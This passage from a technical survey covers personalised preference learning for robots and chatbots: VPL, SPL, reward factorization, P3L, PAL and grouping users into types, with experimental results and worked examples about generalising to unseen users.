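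The system learns the styles from demonstrations. One encoder turns a demonstration into a task code, which identifies one task from a short list (placing a cup or pouring coffee, for example). A second encoder turns the same demonstration into a style code, with a value between −1 and 1 on each axis. A decoder takes both codes and reproduces the demonstrated trajectory, so it acts as the conditioned policy. The system has no reward model.

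Nothing so far stops the style code from meaning one thing for cups and another for coffee. The researchers therefore label a few demonstrations that show the most extreme styles, giving the same label to the same extreme in different tasks. A small classifier must recover these labels from the style code. Training minimises

squared error in reproducing the trajectories + classification error on the labelled extremes.

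The second term pulls demonstrations with the same label to one point and pushes those with different labels to opposite ends of the scale. Intermediate styles then tend to fall in order between them, although the theory guarantees only the positions of the extremes. In simulations of driving and of three robot arms, this made the scale more consistent across tasks and more orderly than the one produced by a comparison method trained on task labels.

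Three small studies at Virginia Tech tested whether people could use the result. In the first, 14 participants adjusted a real robot arm with a slider. For the coffee task, they had no preview and had to rely on what they had learned from two other tasks. They needed significantly fewer attempts with this slider than with the comparison method's (p < 0.01), and 11 of the 14 preferred it. Each participant had supplied two of the eight training demonstrations, so they weren't strictly unseen users.

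The other two studies used a simulated car with varying speed and following distance to compare clicking on a square with answering preference queries. Ten participants with no practice needed 6.1 clicks or 7.2 queries on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Ten new participants, who first practised with each method for ten minutes, needed 2.1 clicks or 3.9 queries per target style (p < 0.01), and nine of them preferred clicking. The query method had an advantage because its designers had given it speed and distance as features, while the square had to be learned from 24 demonstrations. But its queries were sometimes unhelpful. When one participant needed a higher speed and a shorter distance, or the reverse, the method often offered only pairs in which both rose or both fell.

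In all three studies, the researchers assigned the target styles at random, so the results show that people can steer the robot to a given style, but not that the scale includes the style they would have chosen. For example, a slider for distance doesn't help someone who cares about the arm's speed. Participants also complained that the axes had no labels, and most people could probably manage only two or three axes on a screen. However, people who judge each style by watching it don't need to know their own habits. This matters because many students in Basu and colleagues' simulator failed to recognise their own driving.

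### Inferring a code from answers

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, trains on many users' answers, grouped by user but without names or personal details. From these answers it learns what the code should contain and how to work it out, without needing named objectives or labelled styles.

VPL has two networks. The encoder reads a set D_u of one user's queries and answers and produces q(z | D_u), a bell-shaped distribution over possible codes. The mean is the encoder's best guess at the user's code, and the variance reflects how uncertain the guess is. The second network is a reward model r(s, z), which scores a state s for a user with code z. (The robot experiments ask users to compare states, not whole trajectories.) The Bradley-Terry model becomes

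P(s₁ preferred to s₂ | z) = σ(r(s₁, z) − r(s₂, z)).

If the code is any good, a reward model that receives it should predict the user's answers well. Training therefore adjusts both networks together to maximise the following quantity, averaged over users:

average of log P(answer | s₁, s₂, z), with z drawn from q(z | D_u) − λ × KL(q(z | D_u) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the user's distribution with the prior p(z), a single bell curve that represents codes before the robot has asked anything, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one dimension of the code, with mean μ, standard deviation σ and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the divergence is

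½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This penalty is 0 when the encoder returns the prior, and 2.3 for a confident, distinctive code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. It keeps users' codes close together in a region that the prior covers, which matters because the next step trains the policy on codes drawn from the prior.

Before that, the rewards need a common scale, since their fitted size can vary between users. Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward of a state with the average probability that the user prefers it to each of 1,000 other states from the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1. If a state's raw reward exceeds that of every comparison state by 2 for one user and by 20 for another, its scaled rewards are 0.88 and 1.00.

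The scaled reward is a Borda count for a single user. Unlike the pooled version, it doesn't mix people's preferences, but it still depends on which states are in the comparison set. It can also flatten differences among the best states, since leads of 5 and 10 points become 0.993 and almost exactly 1. In the maze task described below, it still gave higher success rates than unscaled rewards or two simpler corrections. One of those corrections, which divided by the average reward for each code, failed badly.

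For each stored robot trajectory, the program draws a code z from the prior and computes the scaled reward of every state under that code. It then trains the policy π(a | s, z) on the results offline, without new attempts by the robot. A new user answers a few queries, the encoder turns the answers into a distribution q(z | D_u), and the robot runs the policy with a code drawn from that distribution. None of the networks needs further training.

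### What the VPL experiments tested

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four simulated control tasks and averaged the results over five training runs. The users were programs that answered according to a fixed goal or ranking.

| Task | Users | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 2, later 10 | Where they want the robot to go |
| Moving a box with a robot arm | 2 | Which of two places the box should go |
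| Putting away a bowl | 5, later 100 | How they rank five places in the home |
| Tidying a kitchen | 2 types | Whether they sort by function or by material |

In the maze, a policy trained on one pooled reward settled on a wrong goal. VPL's policy reached the right goal nearly as often as one that was given the user's goal from the start. With the robot arm, VPL usually placed the box correctly, while the locations chosen by the comparison methods did not depend on the user. VPL also did much better than the alternatives in a maze with ten goals and in the bowl task with 100 users.

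The method can also use the encoder's uncertainty to select the queries whose answers would be most informative about z. Policies based on these queries needed half as many answers to perform as well as policies based on random queries. Selection matters because some queries don't help distinguish between users. In the kitchen task, for example, two users who sort differently still agree on where some objects go, so asking about those objects doesn't help tell them apart. VPL's accuracy in that task rose with the number of questions.

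These tasks make users easy to tell apart. With two maze goals, one informative answer identifies the user. Finding someone's favourite among five places takes at most four comparisons if they answer consistently. In the bowl and kitchen tasks, the robot picks the location with the highest predicted reward and reaches it with ready-made motions, so only the maze and arm tasks test a learned policy π(a | s, z).

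None of this tests the method on a person with new preferences, as Barreto and colleagues pointed out. The bowl task would have made such a test simple, because five places can be ranked in 120 ways and at least 20 of those rankings belonged to none of the 100 users. Kalra and colleagues later tested VPL on out-of-distribution users as a baseline for their own method.

In the language experiments, VPL still predicted preferences better than the pooled model when the researchers flipped a quarter of a user's answers at test time. With half flipped, the answers carry no information, and VPL did about as well as the pooled model. A new user who answers carelessly should therefore get roughly average treatment, at least if the errors are random. A consistent bias, such as always picking the option shown first, could push the encoder's code for that user in a particular direction.

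### When the reward model ignores the code

VPL can do well on its training objective and still give every user the same robot behaviour, whatever they answer. This happens if the reward model learns to predict answers from the states alone, without using z. Distinguishing between users then doesn't improve the predictions, so the encoder returns roughly the prior for all of them, which reduces the KL penalty to almost zero. Machine-learning researchers call this posterior collapse (the posterior is the encoder's distribution given the answers).

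This can be the better solution for the training objective. Suppose two equally common types of user always disagree. Without a code, the best prediction for each answer is a probability of 0.50, which gives a log probability of −0.69. A code that allows a prediction of 0.95 raises this to −0.05, a gain of 0.64 per answer. If the code has the mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5 used above, its penalty is 2.3λ, so using it improves the objective only when λ is below about 0.28. If the two types disagree on just one query in ten, the average gain falls to 0.064 and λ must be below about 0.03. A household robot's users probably agree on most things, such as not wanting to be hit, so its data could be closer to the second case.

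VPL can also collapse when the penalty has almost no effect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found collapse with λ as low as 0.0000003. With two types of user and a smaller language model, VPL collapsed at this value but not at one ten times larger. They attribute the collapse to noisy, complicated answers, which make the code unreliable early in training, so the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model can already make passable predictions from the states or texts being compared, so the encoder then never gets a useful signal.

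Their remedy comes from an experiment with imaginary users. For every real user, they created an opposite by swapping the preferred and rejected options in each answer. The encoder gave both users the same distribution when VPL had collapsed, but when VPL was working, the two distributions had means of opposite sign and nearly equal variances. This makes sense because two users who disagree about everything are at opposite ends of the preference scale, and their answers are equally informative.

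Kim and Kim turn this pattern into an extra training penalty:

½ [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η × ½ [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)].

Here μ is the mean of the code, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, the subscript marks the swapped user, cos is cosine similarity and η balances the two parts. The first part is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point in the same direction. The second is 0 when the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that gives every user the same non-zero mean now receives the full penalty from the first part.

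Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) makes two further changes. First, it passes the code through a series of transformations so that its distribution can follow shapes other than a bell curve. In these transformations, information that reverses when the answers are swapped controls how far the code shifts, and information that stays the same controls how much it stretches. Second, the reward model gives the code more influence when the user's answers carry a stronger signal.

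The comparison used text and language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each user type followed GPT-4's ratings of one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and every test user's type also appeared in the training data. "Active units" are the share of the code's dimensions that vary noticeably between users, so 0% means complete collapse.

| Model and number of user types | Pooled model | VPL | SPL | VPL active units | SPL active units |
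|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, two types | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| 3 billion, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| 8 billion, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| 8 billion, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely and predicted no better than the pooled model. SPL gained about five percentage points in preference accuracy and added less than 2% to training time, so there is little practical reason not to use it.

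With two types, the gain was only about one point, and the table shows that VPL's accuracy was almost the same as the pooled model's even though its codes varied a great deal between users. Codes can therefore vary between users without improving predictions. A better check is to replace a user's code with a random draw from the prior and see whether predictions get worse. Kim and Kim also ran this test, and replacing VPL's codes made a negligible difference throughout training.

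We can't assume these results hold for robots. VPL clearly used its codes in the maze, where two users with different goals disagree so sharply that ignoring the code would hurt performance badly. Collapse seems more likely with real people whose preferences differ subtly, and nobody has measured how much SPL would help with such users.

### Codes between and beyond the training users

A new user's code will rarely match a training user's exactly. If it lies between codes that the network has practised with, there is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour, at least when rewards have the form w · φ(τ). Suppose one trajectory τ is the best available for a user with weights w₁ and also for a user with weights w₂. For any alternative τ′,

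w₁ · [φ(τ) − φ(τ′)] ≥ 0 and w₂ · [φ(τ) − φ(τ′)] ≥ 0.

The weights of a user in between are an average of w₁ and w₂, so the same inequality holds for them and τ is their best trajectory too. When the two users want different trajectories, the nearer user's trajectory is usually only slightly worse for someone in between than their own best one.

This argument does not extend to users outside the range covered in training. In the mug example, the high path is at (0.9, 0.2) and the wide path is at (0.2, 0.9). Suppose there is also a low path at (0, 0.8). Everyone with weights between user A's (1, 0) and user B's (0, 1) prefers the wide path to the low one, so training on these people never favours the low path. User C, with weights (−1, 1), gives the low path 0.8 and the wide path 0.7, so C's best option is one that training has taught the robot to avoid. The network will still produce an action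 for C's code, but nothing in training determined whether that action is good.

In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. Each "user" was a set of weights on objectives such as speed and energy use. The researchers removed some preferences from the middle of the training data, or from both ends, and then evaluated policies on the missing ones. The table shows the average squared gap between the returns a policy achieved for missing preferences and the best returns that a separate network predicted for them. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

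| Simulated robot | Earlier method, middle missing | Earlier method, ends missing | MODULI, middle missing | MODULI, ends missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 160 | 370 | 140 | 250 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 290 | 70 | 170 |
| Hopper, two objectives | 1,100 | 1,370 | 220 | 2,420 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,600 | 2,240 | 1,280 | 2,380 |
| Swimmer | 16 | 39 | 6 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 650 | 1,450 | 150 | 280 |

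Both methods did worse on all six robots when the ends were missing. The comparison is imperfect because the predicted best returns may be less accurate at the ends.

Simple imitation got very low returns on preferences missing from the data. MODULI is a diffusion model, which produces a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one. Its basic version tended to follow the nearest preference in the data instead. A robot that failed this way would behave competently but follow somebody else's preferences. That is safer than erratic motion, though it may be harder to notice.

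To handle preferences outside the training data, Yuan and colleagues' method, MODULI, trains an additional network to learn how trajectories change as the preference weights change. For example, if the robot's movements get larger as the user puts more weight on speed, the network learns that trend. For a new user whose preference falls outside the data, the robot starts from the nearest known preference and continues the trend by the remaining distance. This helped on most of nine tests in which the training data lacked the extreme preferences, but it extended the range of good behaviour only slightly. It also relies on the trend continuing beyond the data. On the two-objective Hopper test without extreme preferences, MODULI did clearly worse than the earlier method (2,420 against 1,370).

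A policy can also fail for a new user whose code lies between those of two training users. If one training user wants the microwave opened and another wants the kettle moved, the code halfway between theirs doesn't correspond to any sensible task, and the robot might reach for the space between the microwave and the kettle. Interpolation works best for preferences that vary by degree, such as speed or distance.

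With learned codes, the encoder may also give an unfamiliar user the wrong code before the policy does anything. User C agrees with B about the laptop, so a few answers from C could produce almost exactly B's code. The policy would have trained on similar codes, so it would carry the mug along B's path with no sign of an error. Swapping A's answers creates an imaginary user who wants the mug low, as C does, but this doesn't solve the problem because SPL uses swapped answers only to train the encoder and never trains the reward model to predict them. Training the policy on random codes, as VPL does, doesn't solve it either, because the rewards for codes that belong to no real user are themselves unverified estimates from the reward model.

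A robot could at least check for codes that are very unlikely under the prior, and respond to them by asking more questions or moving more cautiously. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the distribution over codes could help to identify rare users. This wouldn't detect C if the encoder had already given C the code for B. Comparing C's later answers with the predictions for B's code would reveal the error, provided that some of the questions were about height.

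## Building a new user's reward from shared preference directions

An encoder that turns answers into a code can give an unfamiliar person the wrong code, as it might with user C. A simpler approach works without an encoder. It assumes everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few basis rewards, and it fits a new user's weights directly to their answers. This is the formula r_u(τ) = w_u · φ(τ) again, with the basis rewards as the features φ. The hard part is finding a basis that also suits people who weren't in the training data.

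### A few numbers per person

The rewards that 1,000 users assign to 1,000 trajectories form a table of a million entries. If each user's reward is a weighted sum of the same five basis rewards, the table can be computed from five weights per user and five basis reward values per trajectory, or 10,000 numbers in total. Each new user adds only five weights. Recommender systems use the same assumption to predict which films somebody will like from a handful of ratings.

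Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply this to chatbots in *LoRe*. They use the Bradley-Terry model to learn the basis and the training users' weights at the same time. For a new user, they freeze the basis and fit only the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow negative weights but penalise large ones. For a new user, they minimise

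−Σ log σ(w_u · Δφ) + (β/2) × ‖w_u‖²,

where Δφ is the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the basis fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression and has a single best solution. Learning the basis is harder, because many different bases make identical predictions. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight changes nothing, and neither does mixing the features and unmixing the weights to match. An engineer therefore can't assume that any one basis reward stands for something recognisable, such as "keep the mug high".

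Shenfeld and colleagues also choose each question to test whatever the earlier answers have tested least. They score a possible question by Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ, where

H = Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ + βI.

The sum is over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability of the answer, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a robot has asked eight questions about the mug's height, each with Δφ = (1, 0) and p = 0.5, and β is 1. Then the diagonal entries of H are 3 and 1. Another height question scores 1/3 and a question about the laptop scores 1, so the robot should ask about the laptop. For the same reason, a robot that had asked C only about the laptop should ask about height next.

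With this method, Shenfeld and colleagues estimate a person's weights from 10 to 20 answers. In a test with real users, the personalised replies beat GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time. Part of the method suits chatbots better than robots, because it generates new pairs of replies with the features it needs, while a robot would usually have to pick from trajectories it has already recorded or simulated.

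### Finding directions without knowing who answered

Both of those methods require data showing which answers came from the same person. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, avoid this requirement with decomposed reward models. They use an existing language model to compute features φ for the preferred and rejected replies in each query, subtract one reply's features from the other's, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. Each direction w_i becomes a basis reward, w_i · φ.

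In the mug example, the high path has features (0.9, 0.2) and the wide path has (0.2, 0.9). User A prefers the high path, which gives a difference of (0.7, −0.7). User B prefers the wide path, which gives (−0.7, 0.7). Both differences lie on one line, so PCA returns the direction (0.71, −0.71), which means "higher, even if closer to the laptop". PCA measures only variation, so the sign is arbitrary. But the sign matters a great deal to people, so Luo and colleagues argue that both w_i and −w_i need to be considered. Here the opposite direction, (−0.71, 0.71), is exactly what user C wants, although neither A nor B has C's weights.

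The crowd's answers have little effect on these directions. PCA works from products of the form zzᵀ, where z is one of the differences. Reversing an answer changes z to −z and leaves the product the same. Answers matter only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first, and which is close to zero when the answers of users with opposite aims cancel out. The directions therefore depend mainly on how the trajectories in the queries differ. This should help with unseen users, because the basis isn't tied to what the training users liked. But trajectories may vary a lot along a direction that nobody cares about.

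Luo and colleagues give an approximate derivation linking PCA to the Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't show which directions matter to people. For small x, log σ(x) is about −0.69 + x/2 − x²/8. If the differences average zero, the x/2 term averages to zero, and a direction of fixed length fits best where the variance is lowest. The case for using high-variance directions therefore rests on experiments.

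Those experiments tested text qualities, such as humour or scientific rigour, instead of individual people. For each quality, the method fitted the weights of 100 directions to five example answers. The table shows average preference accuracy with features from two reward models.

| Basis | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 71.4% | 84.4% |
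| 100 random directions, better of two types | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 PCA directions | 90.0% | 93.1% |

PCA directions worked best, gaining 19 points with the smaller model, but random directions gained 13. Much of the benefit therefore came from having many directions and a few of the new user's answers to choose between them. Both feature extractors had also been pretrained on huge amounts of text, and most robots have no equivalent feature extractor.

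### How P3L works

Kalra and colleagues adapted the idea to robots in Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), the method whose kitchen and highway results were discussed earlier. P3L has to learn its own features from a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of trajectories.

The encoder starts as a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of a trajectory. Kalra and colleagues freeze this network and train a small addition that summarises the whole trajectory as one vector. Its training loss is

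max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α).

The vectors a, p and n represent three trajectories, and α is a margin. The loss falls as a moves closer to p and further from n, and it reaches zero once n is further away than p by at least the margin. The two versions of P3L choose these trajectories differently:

- In the anonymous version, a and p are the same trajectory with different amounts hidden, and n is another trajectory. Nobody's preferences are involved.
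- In the version with identities, one person preferred both a and p, and somebody else preferred n. Trajectories that please the same person end up close together.

The second version suits simulated users who want entirely different things, but it could cause problems with real people. If two people both like smooth motions, the loss will push some of those motions apart.

P3L then applies PCA to the preferred-minus-rejected differences and keeps each resulting direction and its negative. An engineer must choose how many directions to use. Kalra and colleagues used two for the reaching task, three for the highway, ten for the humanoid and one per task in the kitchens.

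When a new user answers some queries, P3L checks how well each direction would explain the answers on its own. Let L_i be the average of log σ(w_i · Δφ) over the user's answers. The weight on direction i is

k_i = exp(L_i) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ).

Suppose two directions have averages of −0.2 and −1.2. Their exponentials are 0.82 and 0.30, so the weights are 0.82/1.12 = 0.73 and 0.30/1.12 = 0.27. The user's reward for a trajectory τ is (0.73w₁ + 0.27w₂) · φ(τ).

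Because L_i is an average, these weights stay at 0.73 and 0.27 whether the averages come from five answers or 500. More answers make the averages less noisy but don't in themselves push the weights closer to 0 or 1. The rule comes from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, who sum the losses instead of averaging them. With sums, five answers like these would give the first direction a weight of 0.993, but one mistaken answer can reduce a good direction's weight to almost zero. Lee and colleagues limit this risk by counting errors, so a single answer can add at most one point to a direction's total loss.

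P3L's soft weights are less of a problem than they seem because it keeps both signs of each direction. If a user doesn't care about a direction, w_i and −w_i explain the answers about equally well, so they get about equal weights and cancel out. If the preferred trajectories are on average m further along w_i than the rejected ones, the weight on w_i is e^m times the weight on −w_i. When these averages are small, the combined direction is close to the user's average preferred-minus-rejected difference, restricted to the basis. The combined direction's length doesn't affect which trajectory ranks first. This may be why accuracy on the reaching task was already around 90% with few answers and hardly changed with more.

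P3L doesn't need a new reward model for each new user, but it still trains a new policy for each one. This training took 200,000 simulated steps for the highway task, 7 million for the reaching task and 10 million for the humanoid. Kalra and colleagues report that P3L trains in one to 14 seconds, compared with five hours for VPL on the humanoid, but those times are too short to include policy training. A household robot would need either a good simulator of the home or a conditioned policy that accepts the fitted weights as its user code.

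### Tests on unseen users

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on out-of-distribution users by leaving each simulated user out of training in turn, with five training runs per user. They then gave P3L and VPL 30 answers each from the left-out user. The "±" figures are standard deviations.

| Task and measure | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, preference accuracy | 42.7% ± 30.3 | 81.3% ± 10.0 | 78.0% ± 8.6 |
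| Highway, policy return | −5.3 ± 12.1 | 4.9 ± 20.6 | 7.1 ± 17.8 |
| Reaching, preference accuracy | 42.3% ± 36.2 | 100% ± 0 | 94.3% ± 9.8 |
| Reaching, policy return | 19.6 ± 2.3 | 32.6 ± 1.6 | 22.7 ± 5.3 |

P3L predicted the new users' answers far better than VPL in both tasks. VPL's averages don't show how extreme its results were for individual users. In the reaching task, it got every answer right for one new user and every answer wrong for another, so it seems to have assigned new users to codes that had little to do with their preferences.

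The wide spreads in the highway returns come from averaging users whose rewards have different scales. Avoiding collisions can earn at best 0, for example, while driving in the right-hand lane can earn about 30. Looking at one user at a time is more informative:

| Unseen highway user wants | VPL accuracy, return | P3L with identities | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 0%, 5.6 | 68%, 5.4 | 74%, 5.1 |
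| The right-hand lane | 68%, 0.7 | 92%, 29.8 | 90%, 29.8 |
| No collisions | 60%, −22.1 | 84%, −20.6 | 70%, −13.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the highway was for the user who wants the right-hand lane. For the user who wants speed, VPL's policy earned as much reward as P3L's, even though VPL got every test answer wrong. All three policies did badly for the cautious user.

These new users are also easier to serve than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. Each one cares about a single objective, so nobody wants a mix such as mostly speed with a little caution. In the reaching task, moving to the left goal means moving away from the right one, so a basis that keeps both signs can represent someone who wants the left goal even if the training users only wanted the right. In the highway task, each user has ten test queries, so a single answer changes the accuracy of a training run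 by ten percentage points.

VPL may not be a strong baseline here either. Kalra and colleagues had trouble training it on the humanoid and kitchen tasks, where its codes became invalid numbers. On the humanoid, they gave VPL one answer per user, while P3L had 250. One answer can't distinguish between five kinds of user, so P3L's lead in that task shows little about the two approaches. The comparison with the pooled reward is more useful. The anonymous version scored 77.9%, less than two points above the pooled reward, while the version with identities reached 88.3%.

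### Good predictions and failed tasks

The four-task kitchen test shows that preference accuracy can be a poor predictor of behaviour. This test should be easier than the previous one because each simulated user supplies 180 answers and wants the same thing as one of the training users.

| User wants | Anonymous: accuracy | Anonymous: task success | With identities: accuracy | With identities: task success |
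|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave opened | 75.6% | 17.8% | 79.1% | 52.6% |
| Kettle moved | 69.3% | 0.4% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Light switched on | 67.3% | 0.2% | 77.6% | 99.8% |
| Burner turned on | 76.4% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 38.4% |
| Average | 72.2% | 4.6% | 78.4% | 66.1% |

The two versions' average accuracies differ by six points, but their success rates differ by more than 60. Both used the same algorithm to train the policy, so the difference in success must come mostly from the learned rewards. Within one version, higher accuracy for a user didn't always mean a better policy either. With identities, the reward model predicted the burner user's answers best, but that user got the worst policy. VPL's accuracy in this kitchen was 51.7%, close to guessing, but it succeeded in 10.3% of attempts, more than twice as often as the anonymous version. All of VPL's successes were for the microwave user.

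The accuracies were even closer in the kitchen with three tasks. For the user who wanted the light switched on, accuracy was 84.0% without identities and 85.3% with them, but the success rates were 0% and 97.0%.

This can happen when the reward model ranks just one wrong task above the right one. Suppose the queries compare attempts at the four tasks, and a user wants the light on. The model ranks opening the microwave first, the light second and the other two tasks below. It is right in two of the three comparisons that involve the light, or 67%, but a policy that maximises this reward opens the microwave every time. Accuracy counts every pair equally, while the policy's behaviour depends on which task has the highest reward. Other errors could produce the same figures, such as a reward that favours attempts which almost reach the switch.

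When Kalra and colleagues left out the fourth user in the reaching task, VPL and both versions of P3L predicted 100% of the test answers, but their policies scored 17.5 for VPL, 35.0 for P3L with identities and 15.1 for anonymous P3L. The fifteen test queries were evidently too few, or too easy, to distinguish a good reward from a mediocre one. Asking the new user to compare a few of the trained policy's own attempts would be a better test.

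### Prototypes instead of directions

A direction implies that more is always better, or always worse. Many preferences about robots aren't like this. Someone may want the mug at a height of 0.5, neither skimming the table at 0.1 nor up at 0.9, and no weight on height alone ranks 0.5 first. One solution is to make each person's reward depend on the distance from an ideal point. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, do this with

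r_u(x) = −‖f(x) − f(a_u)‖², where a_u = Σₖ w_{u,k} pₖ.

Here x is the option the user is judging, f is a learned map and a_u is the user's ideal point. The points pₖ are prototypes that all users share, and a user's weights on them are never negative and add up to 1. With an ideal height of 0.5, and f leaving heights unchanged, heights of 0.1 and 0.9 both score −0.16 and 0.5 scores 0. (A linear reward could do the same if the encoder happened to supply a feature for the distance from 0.5.)

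A second version of PAL is closer to P3L. Its prototypes are functions that each turn the chatbot's prompt into a preferred direction, and a user's direction is a weighted mix of those directions. In both versions, a new user needs only a new set of weights. Before the user has given any answers, the average of the training users' weights can serve as a first guess.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, with users who preferred either longer or shorter ones. The second version, with two prototypes, predicted 92.8% of training users' answers. With ten answers from each unseen user, it reached 91.6%. A personalised method that trains the language model directly on people's answers fell from 91.0% for training users to 55.3% for unseen ones, because it treats all new users alike. The labels came from a rule about length, so PAL only had to identify which of two types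 each new user was.

Bose and colleagues ran PAL on the same collection of summaries with the real annotators' answers. They used 20 people for training and 20 as unseen users, who supplied 50 answers each. They also used PRISM, a set of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Filtering left 643 training users and 643 unseen users, with about four answers each for fitting.

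| Data | Method | Training users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferences set by length | PAL | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Summaries, real annotators | Pooled model | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| | PAL | 64.1% | 64.9% |
| | LoRe | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | Pooled model | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| | VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| | PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| | LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

With real annotators, PAL's accuracy for unseen users was 27 points lower than with the length rule. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since real people are less consistent than a rule. On PRISM, PAL did well for training users but worse than the unpersonalised pooled model for new ones. PAL and VPL improved little as new users supplied more answers.

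LoRe did much better on PRISM, but Bose and colleagues both designed LoRe and ran the comparison. A ten-point gain over the pooled model from about four answers per person is surprisingly large, and I would want another group to reproduce it. On the summaries, LoRe's lead over the pooled model for unseen users shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the researchers used 150 answers from each training user instead of 100.

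PAL's image results are less informative about new users. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, PAL predicted 70.5% of training users' answers, against 68.0% for an earlier pooled model. Chen and colleagues found that PAL could beat earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same preferences, so personalisation can't explain the improvement. They suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed much of the natural disagreement. When they added disagreement artificially, with one group preferring red-tinted images and another blue-tinted ones, PAL reached 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%.

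### When the basis lacks the right direction

If PAL's prototypes correspond to users A and B, no mixture of them represents a preference for a low mug, so B is the closest match for C. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to people outside the region its prototypes enclose. LoRe has a similar restriction because its weights can't be negative. P3L can reverse any of its directions, so it can represent C.

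It still can't serve the user who wants the mug kept level if no direction involves tilt, however many answers that user gives. The resulting limit on accuracy is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a user answers consistently and the trajectories in the queries differ equally in every direction. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the user's true direction and the closest one in the basis, accuracy can't exceed

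1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

If tilt is missing from the basis, a user who cares equally about height and tilt has ρ = 0.71 and a limit of 75%. For a user who cares only about tilt, the limit is 50%, the same as guessing.

In an example from language models, Lee and colleagues trained a set of reward models that share most of their network, then reweighted them using people's judgments of harmlessness. Reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%. Fine-tuning a reward model on the harmlessness data reached 73.3%, so the judgments were predictable, but the method found no weighting that predicted them nearly as well.

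A direction can be missing because the encoder never learned it, or because PCA ranked it too low. PCA discards directions along which the training trajectories hardly vary. If every recorded trajectory kept the mug nearly level, tilt would be among the first directions discarded. Preference accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because people's answers about those trajectories would hardly depend on tilt either. But the new user's reward wouldn't penalize tilt, so a policy trained on it might spill the coffee.

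Keeping more directions reduces this risk but makes the weights harder to estimate. Luo and colleagues found that with enough answers, accuracy improved with up to about 100 directions, but with only three answers, fewer directions could work better. An engineer might start with a few directions and add more as a user's answers accumulate.

If the model still predicts a person's answers poorly after many queries, the basis could be missing a direction, or the person could be answering carelessly. Repeating some queries would help distinguish the two. If the person gives the same answers both times but the model still can't predict them, the person probably cares about something outside the basis. The robot then needs new features, which means retraining the encoder on trajectories that differ in that respect.

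## One policy for each group of similar users

P3L trains a separate policy for each new user, so a company with 10,000 customers would have 10,000 policies. The company could instead sort users into a few groups, train one policy per group and give each new user the policy of the group they resemble most. Everyone in a group gets the same behaviour, so this personalises less finely than a continuous mixture of directions, but the company has far fewer policies to test and each policy can learn from many people's answers.

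### Why a company might want only a few policies

Kim and colleagues use powered leg exoskeletons as an example. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration classes medical exoskeletons as prescription devices that need special controls. Its order in the Federal Register (2015) requires makers to validate the software, analyse hazards, simulate use under worst-case conditions and run clinical tests. Kim and colleagues argue that these requirements make it very hard to scale up an approach that learns a separate policy for every user.

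The order requires the instructions to explain "all available programs", so one device can have several, and it doesn't require a separate validation for each user. The FDA's newer *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), as summarised by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), lets a maker describe limited, verifiable changes to AI software in advance, including local changes or changes for a defined subpopulation. The guidance is nonbinding, and any change outside the plan needs a new submission. A maker might therefore get approval for tuning an exoskeleton's torque within fixed limits, but a policy that retrains freely on one person's answers would be harder to describe in such a plan.

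The other reason for grouping users is to get more data for each reward model. One person's 50 answers, a few of them careless, may not be enough to train a reliable one. Ten similar people supply 500 answers, and their careless mistakes partly cancel out.

### Early work on user types

Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) sorted people into types in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, which studied a job in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. The 18 participants first swapped roles with the robot and did the drilling three times each to show how they wanted it done.

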